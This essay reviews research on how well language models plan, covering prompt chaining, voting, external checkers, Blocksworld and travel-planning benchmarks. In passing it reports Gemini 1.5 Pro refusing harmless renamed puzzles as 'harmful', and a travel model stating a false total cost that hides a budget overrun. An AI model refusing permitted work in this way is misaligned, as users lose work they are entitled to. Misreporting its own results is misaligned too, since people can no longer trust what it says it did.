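*Think Fast* (2026), which measures time horizons for models that answer without written reasoning, shows that the time a task takes people doesn't always track its depth. In one of its tasks, the Tower of London, the player rearranges coloured balls on three pegs in as few moves as possible. The study estimates human times from earlier psychological research, adding 2.5 seconds for each counter-intuitive move and 1.5 for each peg where the goal is ambiguous, so two puzzles that need the same number of moves can have different times. Solutions run to as many as seven moves, but the longest estimate is 46.2 seconds, far less than someone might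 spend copying a column of figures.

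## Does splitting a task into chained prompts make planning more reliable?

Splitting a task gives each call less to read and decide. In the weekend trip, the first call settles the budget, so the Saturday call can focus on tickets. If the software passes on only the results, later prompts also leave out any muddled reasoning behind them, which makes self-conditioning less likely.

Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*, use a counting argument to explain why small steps are easier to learn. Suppose a problem contains six numbers with ten possible values each, and a model has to memorize the answer to every combination. It needs a table of $10^6$ entries. If it combines two numbers at a time, and each result again has ten possible values, it needs only five tables of 100 entries, or 500 in total. Language models are more than lookup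 tables, but an experiment also supports breaking problems into steps. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on school mathematics, it learned more from 1,000 examples with written steps than from 7,000 with only the answers. The model wrote those steps in a single answer, so the experiment doesn't necessarily show that dividing them among several prompts would help.

Chained prompts can lose information between calls, a problem that a single answer avoids. If the first call passes on only "plain castle ticket", the Saturday prompt lacks the information needed to check whether the guided tour would leave enough money for the rest of the trip. An early error can also carry over into later calls as a fact. If the first call gives the boat's price as 40 euros instead of 70, the Saturday plan may include the guided tour, which leaves 55 euros after food and bed, too little for the boat.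 Copying the original request into every prompt makes both failures less likely but makes the prompts longer again.

### One prompt or two for a household robot

Sim, Da Mota Bruno and Hagiwara (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning*, compared a single prompt covering every type of command with a chain of prompts. They tested both on 100 randomly generated commands from RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots. In the chain, the first call sorted the command into one of 28 categories, and later calls wrote the robot's actions one at a time, using only that category's instructions. This reduced the prompt for writing actions from about 1,802 tokens to 992.

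| Model | Valid plans, single prompt | Valid plans, chain | Average steps before the run ended, single prompt | Same, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7% | 33% | 7.2 | 9.9 |
| Cogito-14B | 17% | 54% | 6.1 | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 88% | 11.2 | 13.8 |

The two small models improved far more than chance could explain. Claude's gain of seven commands in 100 could be due to chance, although its 81% success rate with the single prompt may be too high, since the plans counted as successful often left out required intermediate steps. The longer runs are not separate evidence of better planning. A run that ends early can't succeed, so higher success rates and longer runs tend to go together.

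With the single prompt, the models failed in three ways: they left out details such as the object to pick up, put actions in the wrong order, or switched to ordinary prose partway through. In one example, the command was to take the cola on the table and pass it to the speaker. In the resulting plan, the robot went to the table, found and grasped the cola, and handed it over without first returning to the speaker.

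The chain got this command right, but people had written the missing step into its prompt. Sim and colleagues designed the 28 categories and a plan for each one. The plan for fetching is to go to the object, look for it, grasp it, return to the speaker and hand it over, so the model mainly had to fill in the object and the places. The single prompt probably didn't contain all these plans in the same detail. It was only about 810 tokens longer than the average prompt in the chain, which leaves about 30 tokens for each of the other 27 plans, fewer than the fetching plan takes. Better instructions may therefore explain much of the improvement.

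The benchmark also didn't test the handover between calls. The researchers supplied the correct category for each command instead of using the first call's answer, so they describe the measured gains as an upper bound. If the first call chose the right category 90% of the time and every wrong choice made the plan fail, Claude's success rate would fall from 88% to 79%, slightly below its result with the single prompt. Cogito's would fall from 54% to 49%, still far above its 17% with the single prompt. The study is good evidence that small models benefit from a short prompt with relevant instructions, but it hardly tests whether chaining prompts improves their planning.

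Valid plans also did not guarantee success. On a real robot, all ten plans were valid, but faults in perception and navigation meant that only six tasks succeeded fully.

### Asking for a plan within one call

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, tried to make a model divide up its work without chaining prompts. They replaced "Let's think step by step", a phrase commonly added to questions to make GPT-3 reason, with an instruction to first understand the problem and devise a plan, then carry out the plan step by step. The model planned and carried out the plan in one call, and a second call only extracted the final answer.

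The planning instruction was meant to stop GPT-3 from skipping steps, as it sometimes did with the older instruction. On a sample of 100 school mathematics problems, GPT-3 with the older instruction got 46 wrong. It misunderstood the problem in 27 cases, skipped a step in 12 and miscalculated in 7. A longer version of the planning instruction, called PS+, also told the model to list the relevant quantities and take care with intermediate results. Neither version was aimed at misunderstandings, the most common error.

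On six sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 70.4% with the older instruction to 72.9% with the two-part one and 76.7% with PS+. Asking for a plan accounts for 2.5 points of the 6.3-point gain. Voting made a larger difference. On the school problems, taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy with PS+ from about 59% to 73.7%. The older instruction reached 70.7% with the same voting method.

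Reasoning models now break problems down without being told to, so asking them for a plan probably adds little. The nearest later comparison is in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2026), which split Plan-and-Solve into two chained calls, one to write the plan and the next to solve the problem, and trained three small models for both roles. These chains averaged 32%, 46% and 38% across four tests of mathematics, science and logic, while models of the same sizes trained on R1's written reasoning averaged 48%, 60% and 59%. However, the R1-trained models had about ten times as much training data, and the chains did better on the logic test, so the comparison doesn't show how much asking for a plan still helps.

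### Separating the planner from the executor

A plan written in advance can't account for what happens later, so Xiong and colleagues propose a chain that plans one step at a time. A planner writes a short heading for the next step, giving the kind of reasoning and the subgoal. An executor writes out the step in full, a separate model summarizes it, and the planner uses the summary to write the next heading. The planner is the same language model as the executor, plus a small add-on that increases the model's size by less than 2%.

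The chain runs unsupervised after heavily supervised training. DeepSeek-R1 generated the worked solutions, and another DeepSeek model divided them into steps with headings. Further training favoured the steps that more often led to a correct final answer.

To see what the separation contributes, the researchers took the trained system based on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and ran it with one role missing.

| Version | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
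|---|---|---|
| Planner and executor | 86.1% | 31.2% |
| Executor alone, writing its own headings | 84.2% | 27.1% |
| Planner alone, writing only summaries | 80.0% | 18.4% |

Separating the planner from the executor adds 1.9 points on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 4.1 points on AIME 2024, a harder contest with only 30 problems. The AIME gain is little more than one extra problem solved each time the set is attempted. The executor may also have been at a disadvantage when working alone, because it had learned to work from the planner's headings.

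A better comparison is with a model trained on the same amount of data, with the same kind of step-by-step training, but without separate roles. The separated version scored about 6 to 7 points higher on average with each of the three base models. This supports separating the roles in small models trained to work that way, but it doesn't show that a model without that training would gain as much from one prompt to plan and another to execute.

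Xiong and colleagues also argue that revising the plan is better than fixing it in advance, because a fixed plan assumes that every step will succeed, so an early error spreads. After the first stage of training, their chain beat the two-call version of Plan-and-Solve by 3.4 to 4.0 points. But they trained their own executor in full and the Plan-and-Solve executor only through a small add-on, which they call insufficient for that role, so the difference in training could explain the whole gap.

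Revising the plan did not fix the handover problems either. In the failed runs, the planner sometimes never marked a step as complete and kept returning to it. Guessed answers reappeared word for word under new headings, and the executor sometimes ignored facts it had already worked out.

### A vote on every move

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, into one subtask per move. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and both went into the next prompt.

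With so many steps, even a very accurate model would almost certainly fail somewhere, so the software put every move to a vote. It called the model repeatedly with the same prompt until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. Suppose a single call is right with probability $p$, and take the worst case, in which all the wrong votes agree with each other. The right answer then wins with probability

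$$P_{\text{win}} = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

When $p$ is 99%, the odds that a single vote is right are 99 to 1. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the odds to $99^3$ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. That would be enough for most tasks, but a million moves would still include about one wrong decision on average. If $P_{\text{win}}$ is the chance that one decision is right, the chance of getting all $n$ moves right is $P_{\text{win}}^n$.

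| Accuracy of one call | Single call per move | Lead of two | Lead of three | Lead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | practically 0% | practically 0% | 34% | 98.9% |
| 99.9% | practically 0% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error in 1,000 calls when its answers were short. Meyerson and colleagues required the winning answer to lead by three votes, and the system solved the whole puzzle without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, making a task a thousand times longer raises the necessary lead by only about one vote. The method still needs at least three calls per move, which adds up to more than three million calls for the puzzle.

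Voting is affordable here because each call makes only one move. If a call made 100 moves, each with 99% accuracy, it would get them all right only 37% of the time, so the software would need many more calls before enough answers matched exactly. By the researchers' formula, making 1,000 moves per call would cost roughly 23,000 times as much as making one.

The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, which was only partly true. One move took 18 rounds of voting. The software also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. With a more lenient filter, both of the first two votes were wrong on far more moves than chance would predict. If the model is wrong more often than right on some step, voting makes a correct decision less likely. At an accuracy of 40%, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance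 to 23%. Mehta found hard questions of this kind, on which models gave the same wrong answer run after run.

Meyerson and colleagues present this experiment as a test of execution. They chose the strategy, the step size and the information each call received, so the model did no planning. In a standard strategy for the puzzle, every second move shifts the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A call that knows the previous move can follow this rule without looking ahead. This probably helps explain why the chain completed a million moves, while Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' Gemini chain, which had to find its place in the solution at every call, began to fail at about eight disks.

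There is no comparable rule for planning a two-week trip, so a model would first have to divide the planning into small steps and decide what information each call needs. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model propose ways to split a task and vote on them, and reported promising results on multiplying large numbers. But school textbooks explain how to split a multiplication, so this is only a small step towards planning an unfamiliar task.

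### Programs that check the plan

A run that uses voting is still close to unsupervised. The filter for long or badly formatted answers is a borderline case, because it rejects outputs without using any information about which move is right. A program that checks a plan against the rules of the task is clearly external supervision.

Maher (2025), in *LLMPC*, borrowed such a judge from predictive control, an engineering method that plans several steps ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again from the new situation. In one test, GPT-4o-mini proposed forces to move a weight on a spring to a target. A program simulated each proposal and picked the one with the lowest cost. With one proposal, the cost averaged 8.21 times that of an exact solution. The ratio fell to 2.89 with five proposals and to 1.30 with 15. The model could evidently produce good plans, but not reliably on the first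 attempt.

The other tests are closer to the weekend trip. GPT-4o had to plan a route through several cities, with limited flights and a set number of days in each. After every attempt, a program listed the conditions the plan broke, and the model tried again. The success rate rose from 14.5% with one attempt to 44.6% with up to seven rounds. On scheduling meetings with friends across a city, it rose from 52.5% to 59.5% with 15 rounds of one plan each, and to 67% with nine rounds of three plans. Maher did not test repeated attempts without the program's feedback, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback and how much from trying again.

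Checks on single actions can help even more. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which engineers wrote down what must be true before a robot can take each action. For example, it must be holding a cup before it can put the cup down. When the language model proposed an action too early, the software tried to add the missing steps. A fuller version added a conventional planning program, which took over whenever it could find a complete solution.

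| Tasks solved with GPT-4o | Model alone | With checks on actions | With checks and planning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134 household tasks in ALFWorld | 61.9% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| 16 harder household tasks | 31.2% | 75.0% | 93.8% |

When software checked GPT-4o's proposed actions on ALFWorld, about 23% were invalid at first, and the software repaired 70% of those. In the fuller version, the planning program chose 77% of the actions and the model only 21%, so the 98.5% is very weak evidence of how well the model itself plans. The harder tasks are more informative because the planning program could rarely solve them, and the model chose about 65% of the actions.

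The checks also made strong models' results more repeatable. Byrd and colleagues ran ten of the ALFWorld tasks ten times each. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of success fell from 0.31 to 0.10 with the checks and to zero in the fuller version. For Llama 8B, which had been consistent only because it nearly always failed, the standard deviation rose from 0.09 to 0.39 while the success rate rose from 7% to 77%.

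### When the model judges its own steps

When a chain has no outside judge, the model can rate its own steps. Kang and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on school mathematics. The model proposed several next sentences, rated each one and continued from the one it rated highest. This method did little better than an ordinary chain of thought. Under the same token limit, writing several complete solutions and taking the most common answer worked better than rating steps.

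Such ratings may help little with school mathematics. Kang and colleagues could solve 49 of 50 sampled problems by repeatedly choosing an equation with only one unknown. A solver rarely has to choose between promising approaches, so there are few bad choices for a judge to catch.

Self-rating looks more useful in the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24. With 4, 4, 6 and 8, one solution is $(6-4)\times(4+8)$. Subtracting 4 from 6 doesn't look helpful at the start, but once only 2 and 12 remain, the last step is obvious. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a search guided by the model's own ratings did much better on this game than a single chain of thought or a vote among several. Some of that gain must come from trying many routes, which would help even if the ratings were mediocre.

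Both results come from older models, and neither involves a long plan. A modified version of *LLMPC*'s trip test could give more direct evidence. A researcher could replace the program that lists broken conditions with a prompt asking the model to find them, and keep the number of rounds the same. If success still rose to about 45%, the program would be unnecessary for that task. If it stayed near 15%, the model would be failing to notice its mistakes or failing to repair them, and counting the broken conditions it missed would show which.

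## Does planning that works on one kind of task work on others?

A prompt chain that plans a weekend trip well may be good at planning in general or only at planning trips. To find out, researchers gradually change the task. They change the wording of a problem, make the problem larger, replace it with a different one, or move to everyday tasks with budgets and timetables. Much of this work starts from Blocksworld because researchers can generate unlimited problems and check every answer with a program.

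### Six moves with three blocks

Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, with a yellow block beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with blue on top, yellow in the middle and red at the bottom. A robot hand can hold one block at a time and can't lift a block that has another on top.

| Action | What must be true first | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack red from blue | red is on blue with nothing on top, hand empty | hand holds red |
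| Put down red | hand holds red | all three blocks on the table |
| Pick up yellow | yellow is on the table with nothing on top, hand empty | hand holds yellow |
| Stack yellow on red | hand holds yellow, nothing on red | yellow on red, blue on the table |
| Pick up blue | blue is on the table with nothing on top, hand empty | hand holds blue |
| Stack blue on yellow | hand holds blue, nothing on yellow | blue on yellow on red |

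The order matters because putting blue on yellow after the second action would achieve half of the goal, but the hand would then have to take blue off again before putting yellow on red.

A checking program such as VAL keeps a list of facts about the blocks. It checks each action's conditions against the list, stops if any condition is false, and otherwise updates the list. At the end, it compares the list with the goal. If a plan left out the second action, the program would reject the third because the hand would still be holding red. If a plan stopped after the fourth, every action would be legal but blue would still be on the table. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2024) calls a plan executable if all its actions are legal, and valid if it also reaches the goal.

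### The same puzzle in strange words

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests language models on Blocksworld and a delivery puzzle called Logistics. It also includes the renamed versions on which GPT-4 did so badly, which replace the familiar names with misleading words such as "attack" or with random strings. The prompt still states the conditions and effects of every action, and according to *AlgoPilot* (2026), the model has to work out what the actions do from these descriptions alone. A classical planner, a program that searches for plans using only the formal rules, does equally well on the original and renamed versions.

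A model that does worse on the renamed version must have relied on the familiar words, but that doesn't mean it memorized plans. The phrase "put down" suggests that the hand must be holding something, whereas "attack" does not. Misleading words can also cause other problems, as when Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the renamed problems, claiming that the answers would be harmful. On the other hand, a model that does equally well on both versions may have recognized the puzzle under its new names.

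Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, report a test that helps to separate these explanations. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the ordinary problems but only 10% of the renamed ones, even when the prompt explained how to translate the new words back. So unfamiliar words were probably not its only difficulty, although translating them adds another step where it can make mistakes.

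Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually replaced the names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, solved 67.5% with ordinary names, 47.5% with half the names replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. Chance doesn't easily explain the overall drop from 27 problems solved to 16. The additional failures came from badly formed or illegal actions, which suggests that the model had more trouble applying the rules than choosing a route.

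Scores from different tests are hard to compare. Qwen scored 40% on Debnath and colleagues' problems, while no model from before o1 solved even 5% of the renamed problems in PlanBench. But the problems Qwen was given generally had shorter solutions, and its prompt told it to reason through each position before answering.

### Do worked examples and training carry over?

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether worked examples could teach a model a method. In the simplest problems, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower, so the model only has to find the bottom block and add the rest in order. The examples showed towers of two or three blocks, and the test problems had three to twenty blocks.

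| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Examples explaining why each action is legal | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples of a method for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples of a method for single towers only | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that examples help only when they closely match the problem. The table only partly supports this. The general method, which unstacks all the blocks and then builds the towers, accounted for most of GPT-4's improvement and helped Claude more than the narrow method did. The results for taller towers support their conclusion more strongly, since accuracy fell sharply as the towers exceeded the height of those in the examples.

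A model that had learned the method should be able to build a tower of any height, but small slips could also explain the fall in accuracy on taller towers, since a tower of twenty blocks takes 38 actions. Stechly and colleagues reject this explanation in a similar test with arithmetic, because the models got all 118 possible single steps right but still failed on long expressions. Their result doesn't rule out small slips, because accuracy per step can also fall during a run, as it did in Sinha and colleagues' running sum.

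Examples did carry over to longer problems in one very simple puzzle, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone. GPT-4 Turbo stayed above 90% accuracy until the sequences reached about 30 people.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model Qwen2-7B on 4,000 solved problems from each of eight kinds of puzzle. Each solution was a plan of 3 to 16 actions.

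| Test problems | Executable plans | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 16 actions | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Blocksworld, 17 to 32 actions | 23.5% | 13.5% |
| Tower of Hanoi, not in the training | 35% | 0% |
| Storage puzzles, not in the training | 1% | 0% |
| Renamed Blocksworld | 0% | 0% |

The model would have looked like an excellent planner if Huang and colleagues had tested it only on problems like those in its training. They then tried to improve it by shuffling the sentences that describe each problem during training. This raised the share of executable plans, meaning plans that obey every rule, from 20.1% to 75.5% for the two new puzzles. When the model also wrote out the conditions and effects of each action, all its plans for these puzzles were executable, but none reached the goal. An executable plan can fail, for instance, by picking up the same block and putting it down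 again.

Reinforcement learning did better. The model received full marks for a valid plan and partial marks for an invalid one that matched a stretch of a reference plan. After this training, it wrote valid plans for 12.5% of problems from the new puzzles, and its average on longer problems rose from 34.8% to 41.5%, but it still solved none of the renamed problems. The model was small, and the leading reasoning models have had far more reinforcement learning.

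### From o1 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

Before o1, the best of ten models solved 62.6% of PlanBench's ordinary Blocksworld problems. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that o1-preview, an early version of o1, solved almost all of them. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) then tested it on a wider range of tasks. On the hardest ones, they also had a program check its answers, report errors and let it try again, up to ten times.

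| Problems | o1-preview alone | With a checking program |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 97.8% | not tested |
| The same, with misleading names | 52.8% | not tested |
| The same, with random names | 37.3% | not tested |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 23.6% | 98.2% |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% |
| TravelPlanner | 10% | 65% |
| Trips through ten cities | 4% | 15.5% |

o1-preview did worse on larger problems with ordinary names than on small ones with random names. The classical planner Fast Downward solved every small Blocksworld problem in a fraction of a second, whatever names were used, while o1-preview took at least 40 seconds on average.

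Planning also includes recognizing when a goal is impossible. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 small Blocksworld problems unsolvable by adding a requirement to each. o1-preview correctly labelled 27% of them impossible and wrote a full plan for 54%. When the names in the problems were replaced with random ones, it labelled only 16% of the impossible problems correctly and wrongly labelled 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Given a traveller with 200 euros who insists on a guided tour and a boat trip that together cost more, such a model might also write a schedule that exceeds the budget.

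The best evidence on newer models comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp's *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), since updated with a model from 2026. They generated 45 new problems for each of eight puzzles from an international planning competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench's standard set. Each model had one attempt and no tools, and its prompt included solved examples from two other puzzles. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem.

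| Problems solved out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best classical planner is too small to mean much, because each problem was attempted only once and scores vary by chance. Gemini 3 Pro even solved more Blocksworld problems with random names (39) than with ordinary ones (35). Running all three classical planners on every problem would have solved at least 253 of them. The planners needed one processor core and often finished within seconds, while the language models required large clusters of graphics processors. But the rise from zero to 245 is far too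 large to be due to chance, and several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps.

The renamed problems test whether Gemini 3.1 Pro was relying on familiar puzzles. Despite the random strings, Gemini consistently named the original puzzle in its written reasoning for Blocksworld, Sokoban, a tile-painting puzzle and a transport puzzle, but never for the other four. Renaming reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 for the recognized puzzles and from 141 to 134 for the unrecognized ones. If its score had depended on recognizing the puzzles, it should have lost more on the unrecognized ones.

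This is strong evidence that Gemini does more than match familiar words, but it doesn't show how far ahead the model plans. In Blocksworld, for example, Gemini often used the general method from Stechly and colleagues' examples, and that method needs little lookahead.

### Trips, meetings and budgets

Everyday tasks have less explicit rules than these puzzles, and a plan has to satisfy many of them at once. In TravelPlanner, a model arranges a trip of three to seven days through one to three cities. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes firm requirements, such as the budget and the type of accommodation, and common-sense ones, such as varied meals. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) counts 13 constraints. Small risks add up across constraints, as they do across steps. If a plan had an independent 90% chance of meeting each constraint, it would meet all 13 only about a quarter of the time.

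*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that GPT-4 produced a fully acceptable plan in 0.6% of cases, although it met individual constraints far more often. o1-preview reached 10%, but its prompt already contained all the necessary travel information, so it didn't have to search for anything. The rate rose to 65% with a checking program, but as in Maher's trip test, extra attempts may account for part of the rise.

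*HiMAP-Travel* attributes 45% of ReAct's travel-planning failures to the budget. ReAct is a standard agent loop that alternates reasoning with tool calls. The days of departure and return typically use up 40% to 50% of the money, so an equal allowance for each day doesn't work. On requests with five or more constraints, ReAct succeeded 2.1% of the time, compared with 36.8% for *HiMAP-Travel*'s own system, which divides the planning among several agents.

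Some budget failures are arithmetic errors. In one example from *TravelEval* (2026), a model gave its trip's cost as 2,930 yuan, within the limit of 3,000, but the items it listed added up to 5,420. In another, a model flagged its times as making no sense but still ended both days between 1:00 and 1:30 a.m. Huang and colleagues found a similar result in Blocksworld, where their model could learn to flag wrong steps reliably without writing more valid plans.

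Other failures have little to do with money. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), which tests trip planning for several people, found that missing transport within a city was by far the most common error in plans from four models. A plan might schedule a museum visit after lunch but include no way to get there. *VeriTrip* (2026) describes agents finding a detail that violated a constraint and using it anyway instead of searching again. Looking further ahead would not necessarily prevent either error.

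Success on one scheduling task is also a poor predictor of success on another. Natural Plan is a set of scheduling tests that includes finding a time for a meeting and planning a trip through several cities. o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, solved 94% of the meeting problems but only 1% of the ten-city trips. The ten-city trips were the hardest in their category, so the gap partly reflects problem size, but a developer who tested only meetings would not have discovered the failure on trips.

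Extra reasoning may not help with travel planning. *TREK* (2026) compared 15 models on 800 travel tasks and found that reasoning did not help in the only pair of models that allowed a comparison, though a single pair is weak evidence. In 267 of the tasks, the trip is impossible because of the route, the budget or a missing place or service, so a model that always produces an itinerary will fail a third of the test.

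### Can models plan, or only suggest plans?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who worked on PlanBench and both studies of o1, argues that language models can suggest plans but cannot guarantee that those plans are correct. He therefore recommends pairing a model with a program that checks each plan and reports any errors to the model. The program rejects any plan that breaks its rules, however unreliable the model is.

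The case for this view is still good despite Gemini 3.1 Pro's results. Gemini failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and a reader can't tell from a plan's fluent wording whether it is one of the failures. A classical planner that runs out of time returns nothing, but a language model may return a wrong plan, which the next call in an unsupervised chain will start carrying out. The large gains that o1-preview made with a checker also suggest that models can often find a good plan but don't produce it on the first attempt.

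Kambhampati's remedy is limited because a checker can only enforce rules that someone has written down. These rules are easy to write for stacking blocks but harder for planning a holiday. If nobody writes a rule requiring transport within a city, the checker will accept a plan that leaves it out.

He and his colleagues also described the models before o1 as "approximate retrievers", which produce answers by recalling something similar. This fits GPT-4's results on renamed problems, but it explains Gemini's poorly, since the problems were new and renaming only slightly reduced the number it solved. Valmeekam and colleagues had already called o1 an approximate reasoner, so they don't claim that all models merely retrieve. The point about guarantees is separate, and no benchmark score can refute it, because a model that solved all 360 problems could still fail on the next one.

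The best argument that recent models have a general planning skill is their success on new problems, on problems with random names, and across several unrelated puzzles. Corrêa and colleagues did not train the models on these puzzles, yet the same Gemini model planned how to build towers, make sandwiches for children with allergies and run elevators. Memorized solutions don't explain that range well.

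A general skill should also carry over to puzzles where Gemini did badly. In Rovers, where vehicles on another planet collect samples and send back data, Gemini solved 16 of 45 problems, while the classical planners solved 28 to 34. However, uneven results don't rule out a general method. LAMA uses the same search method for every puzzle, and it solved all 45 elevator problems but only 10 of the tile-painting ones.

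The travel results are harder to explain by good general planning ability, because a model that can write a valid 200-step plan should also be able to include the bus to the museum in an itinerary. Some of the failures come from older models, and others may come from poor arithmetic or misreading the data, so they don't prove that planning itself failed. Running one current model on both kinds of task, with the travel rules written as explicitly as those of Blocksworld, would help show how much of the difference is due to unstated rules.

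Most of these tests also used a single prompt instead of a chain. Gemini sometimes wrote as many as 65,536 tokens of reasoning on one renamed problem, and it could look back at every position it had worked out. A chain that passed on only the chosen actions would lose those positions. The loops with a checking program did chain prompts, but they were supervised.

Many travel-planning agents work in chains, with search results added to the prompt after each step. A model in such a chain can fail before it writes any plan. In *GroupTravelBench*, 13% to 27% of the runs by Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max ended because the model kept repeating its tool calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three other Qwen models almost always finished with a plan.
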